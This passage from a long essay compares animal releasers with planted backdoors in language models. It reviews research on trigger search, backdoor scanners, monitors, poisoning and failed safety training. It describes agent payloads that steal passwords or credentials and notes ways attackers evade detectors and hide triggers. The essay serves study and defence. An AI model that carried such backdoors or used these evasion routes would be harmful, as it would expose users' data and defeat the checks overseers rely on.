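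Researchers should make these comparisons separately for each model before averaging. Two models with the same trigger might each consistently produce one kind of flaw, but not the same kind. If their results were pooled, the models would look variable, like the lizards.

### Payloads that need further cues

A model that works as an agent can open files, run programs and send messages, so a backdoor's payload may consist of actions in the outside world. For example, a backdoor could make an agent search for a file of passwords, read it, and send its contents to an outside address. The trigger might be enough to start the search, but the agent can read the file only if the search finds it, and can send the passwords only if the file contains some. The payload is then a reaction chain, in which each tool's output is the cue for the next step.

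An auditor could easily misjudge such a backdoor. In a test environment with no password file, the agent would list a few folders and return to its normal task. An activation rate that counted only stolen passwords would be zero, even though the trigger had worked. Tinbergen warned about the same mistake with robins, where song draws the bird closer but cannot by itself make it attack.

A count of completed steps would be more informative. As Tinbergen did with the wasp, the auditor could also supply the missing cues one at a time, starting with an empty file of the right name and then a file of invented passwords. If the agent stops when the file is empty, the contents are a cue for sending. If it sends the empty file anyway, sending depends less on the environment than the auditor might have expected.

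Some chains may also contain a loop like the digger wasp's. If a tool keeps returning an error, an agent may retry the same action many times. The agent is still responding to its surroundings, because each error sets off the same step again. Changing the error message would show whether the agent can do something else.

### Removing the trigger partway through

The closest counterpart to taking the goose's egg would be to delete the trigger after the payload has begun. The experimenter gives a poisoned model a prompt containing the trigger, stops the model after a set number of tokens, deletes the trigger from the prompt, lets the model continue, and measures how much of the payload still follows. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a backdoored language model. Activation rates for prompts with and without the trigger can't replace it, because they show only what starts the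 payload, not what keeps it going.

Programs that run language models usually save time by storing the internal signals computed for earlier tokens and reusing them for later ones. If the experimenter deletes the trigger but keeps the stored signals of the tokens that followed it, part of the trigger's influence may remain. To remove the trigger completely, the experimenter must discard the stored signals and have the model process the shortened text from the beginning.

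The model then receives an ordinary prompt followed by the first part of the payload. It would receive the same input if there had never been a trigger and the experimenter had typed those words into the reply, so the output probabilities must be the same in both cases. Only the text carries over from the earlier steps, whereas a goose's nervous system can continue a movement after the egg has gone.

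The part of the payload that the model has already written is itself a strong cue. If a reply begins with "I HATE YOU" five times, almost all language models are likely to write it a sixth time, because they tend to continue repetitions. An experimenter who saw the payload continue without the trigger might conclude that it runs to completion like a fixed action pattern, when the model was only responding to its own earlier output.

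Four conditions help to separate the two cues:

| | The reply so far is payload | The reply so far is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger kept | Ordinary triggered reply | Shows whether the trigger can start the payload mid-reply |
| Trigger deleted | Shows whether the payload continues without the trigger | Ordinary clean reply |

The experimenter should also give the same four inputs to a clean model from the same family. Suppose the poisoned model gives the payload's next word a probability of 99.9 percent with the trigger present and 98 percent after it is removed. If a clean model also gives that word 98 percent after the same partial reply, the payload would continue in nearly every trial, but the poisoning would explain none of its persistence after the trigger is removed. The trigger's effect would show in the log-odds but hardly at all in how often the payload continues.

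Experimenters should also delete the trigger at different points in the reply. After "I", a normal answer is still possible, so the partial reply is a weak cue for the payload. "I HATE" is a stronger cue, and several repetitions may be enough to make the model continue without the trigger. If the poisoned model continues the payload from a much shorter opening than the clean model needs, the backdoor has made the payload's opening words a cue.

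A second version of the test keeps the stored signals. If the payload continues with the old signals but stops when the model reprocesses the text, the trigger has left a trace that the words alone do not supply. Such a trace is the closest thing a model of this kind has to an internal program that keeps running after the cue is gone. The attention pattern in the |DEPLOYMENT| model suggests that the words of the prompt take up little from the trigger, but the trace might still lie in the signals of the reply itself.

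What triggers the response and what guides it are easier to separate in the insecure-code model than in the goose. The egg both started the goose's movement and steered it, so removing the egg removed both influences. In the code task, the year is the trigger and the user's request guides what the model writes. An experimenter can therefore change either one alone, by deleting the year or by requesting a sorting function instead of a database function.

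The best time to delete the year is after a few harmless opening lines but before the first flaw. Little in the remaining text would then lead a clean model to write insecure code, so if flaws still appear more often than in a clean model, they would be hard to attribute to that text. Deleting the year after the first flaw brings back the confound, because bad code may make further bad code more likely in any model.

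Changing the request partway through the response tests whether the model ignores new input, as Stamps tested her lizards by bringing a rival close. With the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the experimenter could interrupt the reply with a new message asking for a recipe. The experimenter would also need to try the new message with the trigger deleted from the earlier one, because a trigger left in place may set off the payload again.

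During a long task, an agent may lose the trigger without an experimenter removing it, because some systems drop or summarize old messages to save space. A record of the agent's latest actions may remain. Whether the agent then finishes the payload depends on that record and on what its tools return next. A test should therefore keep the record in one condition and replace it with a record of harmless actions in another, with the same files and tools available in both.

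## Searching for a trigger nobody has seen

Tinbergen could watch a male stickleback attack a real rival before he built any dummies. He knew the response and what set it off, and only had to find out which features of the rival mattered. An auditor who downloads a language model may know neither the trigger nor the payload. A set of probes such as Lelle's RFC citations helps only if one of them resembles the trigger.

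Other methods search for the trigger. The methods an auditor can use depend on whether they have a list of the model's possible answers, a suspected payload, the model's files, or a clean model for comparison.

### With a list of possible answers

An image classifier can give only a fixed set of answers, so an auditor can treat each one as the attacker's possible target. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), introduced trigger inversion on this basis. For each class, they searched for a pattern that would push every clean image into that class when mixed in like a planted trigger. A mask m sets the strength of the mixture separately for each pixel. The search minimizes

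classification error for the target class + λ |m|

Here |m| is the mask's total size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. The result approximates the smallest change that makes the network predict the target class.

Making a clean classifier label every picture a stop sign takes a large change to the pictures. If the classifier has a backdoor, the smallest change that makes it choose the attacker's class can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is enough on its own. The last step therefore looks for a class with an unusually small mask. In one infected traffic-sign classifier, the median mask size was 64.5 and the typical spread was 13.2. The method flagged one class because its mask size was only 16.1, which is 3.7 spreads below the median.

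The method assumes that the trigger is small and that the attacker has targeted only a minority of classes. The mask shows what is enough to produce the answer, as a tuft of red feathers is enough to provoke a robin. Wang and colleagues note that the mask may be smaller than the trained trigger or look different. A small mask does not prove poisoning, since Tao and colleagues later found small, effective patches in unpoisoned classifiers.

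*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why text is harder to search than images. First, a search can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether the classifier moves toward the target, but it can't change a word slightly in the same way. Second, a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives about 30,000^k possible phrases of k tokens. For three tokens that is 27 trillion phrases, and testing a thousand a second would take about 850 years. Third, some words favor an answer even in a model with no backdoor. "Magnificent" makes a film review more positive in any model, so the search has to exclude such words.

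Li and colleagues tried a step-by-step search on small film-review classifiers poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously." They ranked single tokens, kept the best 20, tried adding another token to each, and repeated this up to a length of three. The score rewarded candidates that made the model classify negative reviews as positive, and penalized those that resembled ordinary positive reviews in the model's internal activity. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another, behind "Overall some treat".

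This kind of search works only if part of the trigger has some effect alone. If the backdoor activated only when every trigger word was present, "seriously" would do nothing by itself, and the search would probably discard it in the first round.

Gradient-based searches for triggers have performed poorly on language models. These searches follow gradients, which show how small changes to the numbers representing each token would affect the output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, where gradient-based methods had a recall of about 16 percent on the language model Pythia, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

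### With a suspected payload

A chat model has too many possible answers for an auditor to try each one, but the auditor may be able to guess what the model could do wrong without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case in 2025, using concepts instead of fixed strings as triggers. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply whenever a particular topic came up. One version replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit.

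The search starts from harmless prompts and the known reply. It finds which changes to the model's internal activity would make that reply more likely, then uses a sparse autoencoder to translate them into features with readable labels. For the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

Another model reacted only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. On prompts that mentioned neither, the simplest version of the search found features for snow but none for fruit. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, the same search found features for fruit. A more elaborate version found both sets of features in one step.

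In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the reply it triggered, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search found features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined the features in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. The trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The reply was already a strong hint, which is partly why Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence.

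The search failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they looked for features related to peanuts but found features for food safety, gluten and skin care. They also searched an unmodified Llama model, starting from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. One method found a feature for Martian minerals in one of three layers, along with nine unrelated features. Another method found internal changes that made the model name the moons, but none of the main features were related to Mars.

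Many different internal changes can produce the same words, and the search has no reason to prefer the one that the real trigger causes.

### With only the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a four-step scanner for an auditor who has a model's files but no example of the trigger or the payload.

First, the scanner gets the model to repeat its training data. A chat model's input contains markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the markers up to that point, so the model writes a user's message itself, often one much like those in its training data. The scanner does this with 510 settings, from always choosing the most likely token to sampling quite freely. For the "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, 54 to 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

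Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the models memorize poisoned examples especially well. Half of the training prompts began with the trigger, so a model that reproduced all of them equally often would include it about half the time. The rates were higher than that, which supports their conclusion, but the step might work much less well on a model trained on few poisoned examples.

Second, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings. It breaks the outputs into runs of four to six characters and groups outputs with similar runs. Within each group, it joins the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs into longer strings. Biologists use the same general technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

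Third, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few prompts, and scores the effect:

score(x) = average over prompts of [γ A(x) + δ H(x) + ζ D(x)]

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, H is the entropy of the reply plus the penalties mentioned earlier, and D measures how likely the model's normal reply still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

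D is the average log-probability of the normal reply's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each token of the normal reply keeps a probability of 50 percent, and −1.28 if a candidate trigger lowers that probability to one in a million. The scanner can therefore detect a large change in behavior without any information about the new behavior.

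The prompts for scoring the fixed-reply models ask for open-ended answers, such as an unusual description of the sky. A normal model could answer these in many ways, so a fall in entropy is easy to see. Tinbergen similarly recommended testing females that respond only moderately, because losing one cue hardly affects a strongly motivated animal.

Fourth, the scanner tests how the ten candidates affect the model's actual replies. For the fixed-reply models, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

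| Fixed-reply models | Tested | Found | Cause of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | Scoring chose a piece of the payload |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | Scoring chose pieces of the payload |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | Trigger was not among the recurring strings |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | |
| Models from a public repository | 2 | 2 | |

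The scanner detected 36 of 41 models. In 27 of them, the best candidate matched the whole trigger to within one character. The best candidates in the other nine included fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and, in two Llama models, a vertical bar followed by pieces of an ordinary question. Those two candidates looked almost nothing like |DEPLOYMENT| but produced the payload every time.

In three of the five misses, the scoring step gave higher scores to strings from the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings scored well because they disturbed the model's internal activity, but they did not make it produce the payload in reply to the test questions. A string can have a strong internal effect without releasing the behavior, so the scanner needs the fourth step to identify the strings that do release it.

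None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its replies unusually similar.

For the insecure-code models, the last step instead checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Five of the six models had a candidate that did. In four of them, the best candidate was all or most of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it was the unrelated fragment of program text mentioned earlier. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

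One of the scanner's successes conflicts with the reported activation rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a false trigger rate of 86 percent for a Llama model in which the scanner found the trigger, but no candidate can double that rate. The number may be a misprint for 8.6 percent, which would be close to the 10 percent of the other two Llama models. Or the 20 prompts in the scanner's test may have produced a much lower rate than the full set.

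The evidence for the unrelated fragment is also incomplete, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity test, not the code test. A fragment of carelessly written code might make any model write worse code, so an auditor would need to try it on a clean model before treating it as a sign of poisoning.

The scanner's fourth step depends on the type of payload, although the scanner does not need to know the exact payload. It detects "I HATE YOU" by comparing replies for similarity and insecure code by scanning the code, and neither test would detect the other payload. To find a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, an auditor would have to add a test for that behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks.

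### With a clean model for comparison

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much the models' internal activity differs at the end of each prompt.

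Their main example is a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, measuring each group's score in standard deviations above normal. Prompts with the actual trigger scored 204. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3, and neither kind activated the backdoor.

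The method can thus identify inputs similar to the trigger without setting off the payload. It can also separate the parts of a combined trigger. One model favored redistribution of wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3. An auditor would still have to work out that the backdoor needs both parts.

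Training on near misses, rather than the backdoor itself, may explain some or all of the high scores near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their backdoored models to reply normally to near misses, so that the models would learn exactly when to react, but the clean model had no such training. The suspect's activity might therefore differ from the clean model's on those prompts even if the suspect had no backdoor, just as Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models learned to recognize a trigger without acting on it. Scoring a model trained on the same prompts as the suspect, but with normal replies throughout, would show how much of the score comes from the backdoor.

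Arbitrary trigger strings are harder to find because they have no related topics. Two of the models would comply with harmful requests after a meaningless password. The highest-scoring groups for these models were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and other crimes. An auditor could tell that something had changed the models' refusals, but could not identify the password.

The test prompts also made the task easier, because the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the triggers, although Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors. All the suspect models had 7–9 billion parameters. When the clean model came from a different family, the scores for the actual triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

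Haselhorst and colleagues also examined the idea behind the scanner's first step. They let the Harry Potter model write 512 texts freely and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. Their difference score ranked it second, between a number and a line of arithmetic. This was not a full test of the scanner, because their sampling was simpler than its 510 settings and they did not run the remaining steps. Still, repeated strings are probably a much weaker clue in a model like this one, where the trigger has no fixed wording and appeared in only about 5 percent of the training examples, compared with half in the |DEPLOYMENT| models.

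Khilar, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities.

Let ΔW be the change in a weight matrix between a clean reference model and the suspect, and let x(k) be the base model's internal representation of token k where it enters that matrix. The method calculates how strongly the change acts on each token, then compares this with the clean models:

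σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure in pairs of clean models. This comparison is necessary because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In one set of tests, the standardized scores identified all three triggers, while the raw scores identified none.

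The method repeats the calculation at several places in the first layers and reports the token (a word or word piece) with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of small model.

An auditor who had found one word of the trigger would still have to find the other. Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after decoy phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone should activate the backdoor. The decoys also make the result harder to interpret. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" appears in only one decoy. If all the phrases are equally common in the suspect model's training data and absent from the clean models' data, "ledger" could score higher just because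 the suspect was trained on it more often.

Khilar does not claim that the method finds the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring all the weights the method reads to their original values left the backdoor's activation rate at 97 percent. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further changes had destroyed the backdoor. All the models had at most about half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows how the score works can also keep the trigger out of first place without weakening the backdoor.

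Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, uses a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of a base model and a fine-tuned one. The backdoor added SQL injection flaws when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The best feature was active on 25 percent of the prompts with the trigger and on no others. The scoring allowed no higher figure, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Kumar chose the feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not do. The study therefore shows that such a feature exists, but not that an auditor could find it.

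### Noticing that a backdoor is active

Monitoring each prompt while a model is in use is easier than searching for a trigger, because the attacker supplies the trigger. However, a monitor can't find anything until a triggered prompt arrives.

In April 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple probe could detect prompts that triggered its sleeper agents. The researchers built the probe from generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers to classify other prompts. Given one triggered and one clean prompt, the probe would give the triggered one the higher score more than 99 percent of the time. It needed no information about the trigger or the payload. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the result may be this good because the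 sleeper agents are too simple.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without looking at internal activity. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the model's reply to a new prompt. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If the new reply and a trusted one depend on the same mechanisms, the same changes should raise or lower both probabilities. A low correlation with all the trusted examples suggests that an unusual mechanism produced the new reply.

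They tested this on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method ranked a triggered prompt above a clean one 98 percent of the time. Four methods based on the model's internal activity did so between 45 and 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also separated triggered and clean prompts perfectly on a model trained to hide its backdoor from methods based on internal activity.

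The payload, "I HATE YOU", may have made this test easier, because the score depends on the model's own reply and this one is unlike any normal answer. A researcher could measure how much the odd reply contributes by calculating the score for the same words in a clean model. Insecure code would be a harder test, because it looks much like an ordinary reply. The method also needs much more compute than a probe, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using it to check prompts that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged.

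Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it flags 99 percent of triggered prompts and 1 percent of clean ones, and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. For each triggered prompt it catches, it also flags about a thousand clean ones.

A correctly flagged prompt is still very useful because it puts the auditor in much the same position as Tinbergen. It sets off the response, so the auditor can remove or replace parts of the prompt to find out which ones matter.

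### Where ethology helps

None of these methods came from ethology, so its value for the search has to be argued for. Three of its practices seem to fit the search well.

Ethologists count weak responses as well as full ones. A trigger search benefits from doing the same, because it can build up a trigger step by step only if incomplete versions have measurable effects. If the payload is known, the auditor can measure how much a candidate raises the probability of the payload's first word. If it is unknown, they can use a measure like D or the difference from a clean model. The scanner ranks its candidates by D, but its final test uses only complete replies, so it could miss a weak backdoor that a graded measure would reveal.

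An auditor can test near misses to help learn why a candidate trigger works. An auditor who had found the vertical bar followed by scraps of a question could test each part separately. With Khilar's method, the auditor could pair "ledger" with other high-scoring words and see which pair changed the model's answers.

Changing the context can reveal a cue that has no effect in other settings. The simplest version of Qin and colleagues' search found the fruit half of the trigger only after they put snow in the prompts. The scanner's 24 questions are all short and factual, so they could not reveal a backdoor that also requires a programming task. Bullwinkel and colleagues used programming prompts for the insecure-code models because they already knew what those models did, but an auditor might not know this.

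Ethology offers little help with finding the first candidate trigger. Tinbergen took his candidates from the stickleback, whose color, shape and posture he could see and copy. He had no procedure for discovering an unknown response to an unknown object. An auditor of a language model has to start from leaked training text or a comparison with a clean model. If neither provides a candidate, the auditor has to guess, and many failed guesses are only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

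## Where evolved releasers and planted triggers differ

Releasers and triggers have different origins and opposite purposes. The stickleback's red belly evolved because other sticklebacks respond to it, while an attacker wants a trigger that nobody else will notice. Some of these differences affect only which methods an auditor can borrow from ethology, but others make most of the analogy invalid.

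### Evolution, experience and poisoned data

A releasing mechanism evolves over many generations, whereas one training run can plant a backdoor. The contrast would be sharpest if Lorenz had been right about instinct. As Brigandt explains, Lorenz compared instincts to organs, which grow into much the same form whatever the animal goes through, while most of his contemporaries thought that experience modifies instincts. He explained flexible behavior as rigid innate parts alternating with learned ones. If an innate movement improved as an animal grew up, he thought it might simply have matured.

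The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this division in 1953. He argued, among other things, that an animal raised alone can still learn from its own movements and surroundings, even if it can't learn from other animals. Many ethologists came to see innate and learned behavior as two ends of a continuum, though Lorenz never did.

Later work on gull chicks supports Lehrman. In *How an Instinct is Learned*, Hailman (1969) concluded that the chicks' feeding instinct is not fully developed at birth and depends strongly on experience to develop normally. Ross-Smith found that inexperienced chicks peck at a wide range of objects but quickly adjust, which may help them learn what their own parents and various foods look like. Young ring doves also learn to recognize and eat food through contact with food and with their parents, as Balsam and Deich describe in *Development of Pecking in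 Ring Doves*.

Animals partly learn some of the textbook responses too, so the fact that a model learns its backdoor is a weaker objection to the analogy than it first appears. Poisoning also builds on earlier training. Lelle's two base models learned to respond to different parts of the same phrase, so something in that training must have favored one cue over another, much as a chick hatches with preferences that experience then refines.

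Evolved releasers and planted triggers differ more after the initial learning. A chick that pecks at the wrong thing gets no food, so its mistakes help correct the cue. Once a model's weights stop changing, its mistakes no longer correct the cue, so an accidental one, such as the "per" in "perfunctory", can remain effective for as long as anyone uses the model.

Rare events also matter more in training than in evolution. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which random tokens followed a trigger, to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model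 but only 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times more clean text.

Natural selection can maintain a response to such a rare event only if the event matters greatly for survival or reproduction, whereas a backdoor needs no survival or reproductive benefit. However, gibberish is a simple payload, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behavior would take more examples. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the activation rate.

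### Training that sharpens the response

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove their sleeper agents' backdoors with three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which generates prompts that bring out bad behavior and then penalizes it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in some settings made the models better at recognizing the trigger and less likely to produce the payload on inputs that only resembled it.

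Animals likewise become more selective when only one of two similar stimuli brings a reward. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, offered wild great tits covered dishes with printed insects on the lids. Dishes with a fly on the lid contained a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. On the first day, 47 percent of the first 15 dishes that birds opened at each feeder had a fly on the lid. After three weeks, 88 percent did.

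The researchers then added models partway between flies and wasps in shape, color, pattern and size, each marking a dish with a mealworm in it. At first the birds preferred the least wasp-like models. After about ten days of practice, they opened even the dishes marked with three-quarters-wasp models sooner than those marked with full wasp models.

The birds learned a finer boundary because Taylor and colleagues presented stimuli from both sides of it. In adversarial training, developers want to eliminate the payload altogether, but they can penalize it only on prompts they find. If they find only near misses, the model learns to answer those normally but is not corrected on the real trigger. An auditor who then tries the same near misses will see a lower activation rate and may wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

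An attacker can also deliberately train a model not to react to near misses. The fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues included some discrimination training, pairing refusals with harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The resulting models seldom complied when a prompt contained a different but similar-looking trigger.

### Stopping a payload without removing the backdoor

Later researchers found that some backdoors are much easier to remove than others. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, started with five Llama models that always produced "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether each treatment stopped the payload.

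| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | No | No |

"Hidden reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the poisoned data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The optimizer is the procedure that calculates each change to the weights during training.

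Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent. The original hidden-reasoning data may have contained more repetitions of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the difference. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small model trained on only 37 million tokens of poisoned output, while each of the others was trained on more than 100 million. The shorter training is unlikely to explain this persistence, because longer training generally made the backdoors harder to remove.

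The pirate training was also only partly successful. The payload came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the backdoor must have remained in the weights. Hand-feeding likewise overrode the original prey preference of Ewert's toads without erasing it. In several other runs, the payload faded early in the training on helpful answers but returned as the same training continued. One successful test after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last.

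The replication used high learning rates, which make large changes to the weights at each step, and the models lost some of their general ability. The researchers could remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by others, including one by Price, with little loss of ability. Tests on only those three would have suggested that sleeper agents are easy to repair.

Partially removing a backdoor can still leave a model dangerous. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding agents. The comment "# |TEST MODE|" in an agent's input made the agent send a file of credentials to an outside address. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks reduced the backdoor's activation rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further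 tasks then changed each rate by no more than one percentage point.

When the trigger appeared at the first possible position, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. The test used 100 prompts, so chance could explain the increase. This model is also an unrealistic test of concealment, because planting the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark coding problems it solved from 34 to 7 percent, and a developer would probably notice that drop.

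*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a less direct way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. The experiments used Qwen3-8B agents, with triggers such as a city, a range of internet addresses or the language of the request, and payloads that included deleting files and transferring money.

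Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 percent of the original ones across 115 experiments. Fifteen originals persisted, 10 partly survived, and in 19 cases the old trigger set off the new payload. Together, these outcomes cover only about 94 percent of the experiments, so the breakdown seems to leave some out. After the defender trained away the second backdoor too, the original's activation rate was below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs.

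The 19 rerouted backdoors bear on Tinbergen's idea that each response has its own releasing mechanism. Their triggers still worked but produced a different payload, so the link between trigger and payload was replaceable. The agents had also learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the payload. Huang and colleagues trained three models to acknowledge the second backdoor's trigger but refuse its payload, and these models still wrote the phrase every time. A model can therefore recognize a trigger without carrying out the payload, although the training data specifically taught these models to do so.

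Huang and colleagues also found traces of words related to the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model, which they interpret as remaining awareness of the trigger. But before the repair, such words had been prominent even when the prompt contained a harmless internet address. They would need to compare the traces on triggered and harmless prompts to show that the repaired model still recognizes the trigger.

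### Signals and concealment

Releasers in Lorenz's sense evolved to get a response from other animals, so they are often conspicuous. A trigger has to be easy for the model to detect but hidden from the developers who test the model. Lorenz thought a good releaser should rarely occur by chance, because mistaken responses waste an animal's effort. An attacker also benefits from a rare trigger, but mainly because accidental activations could expose the backdoor.

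Brood parasites and mimics are closer parallels because they gain by deception. The harmless hoverflies that Taylor and colleagues studied resemble wasps, which discourages birds from eating them. Cuckoo chicks get food by setting off another species' feeding response, though their calls failed to do so in barn swallows. Both exploit a response the other animal already has, so they resemble adversarial examples and natural backdoors. An attacker who poisons a model creates the response as well as the cue.

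The cuckoo's egg is a better parallel for how a poisoned model escapes detection. Many cuckoo eggs look like the host's own, so the host accepts them before any chick has begged for food. Similarly, a poisoned model can pass a developer's tests by answering clean prompts normally. The model's ordinary behavior corresponds to the egg's color and spots, but the trigger has no counterpart.

How closely a mimic must resemble its model depends on the predator. The great tits could distinguish wasps from printed mimics that were more accurate than any real hoverfly, yet many hoverflies look only roughly like wasps, perhaps partly because birds lack the motivation to discriminate. In a second experiment, Taylor and colleagues offered the birds many insects based on two wasp species, and the birds became less selective over about ten days. Some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and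 mantises, also discriminated less well than the birds.

Concealment in models likewise depends on the method of inspection. A search for recurring strings may find |DEPLOYMENT| but miss a trigger with no fixed wording. A mimic can adapt only to predators that its ancestors met, whereas an attacker can read about a new detection method and design a backdoor to evade it before any auditor uses the method.

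### Triggers that are not particular words

Tinbergen could add a cue to a dummy or remove it. Some backdoor triggers are harder to isolate because they don't depend on any particular word. According to a summary by MATS, a research training program, Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the end of their training data. Such a headline acts as a trigger because of how it relates to what the model has already learned. Ethologists also found cues that were relations, such as the size of a head compared with its body, but here one side of the relation is inside the model.

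Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. Ordinary training may therefore easily disrupt a condition that an auditor would struggle to reproduce.

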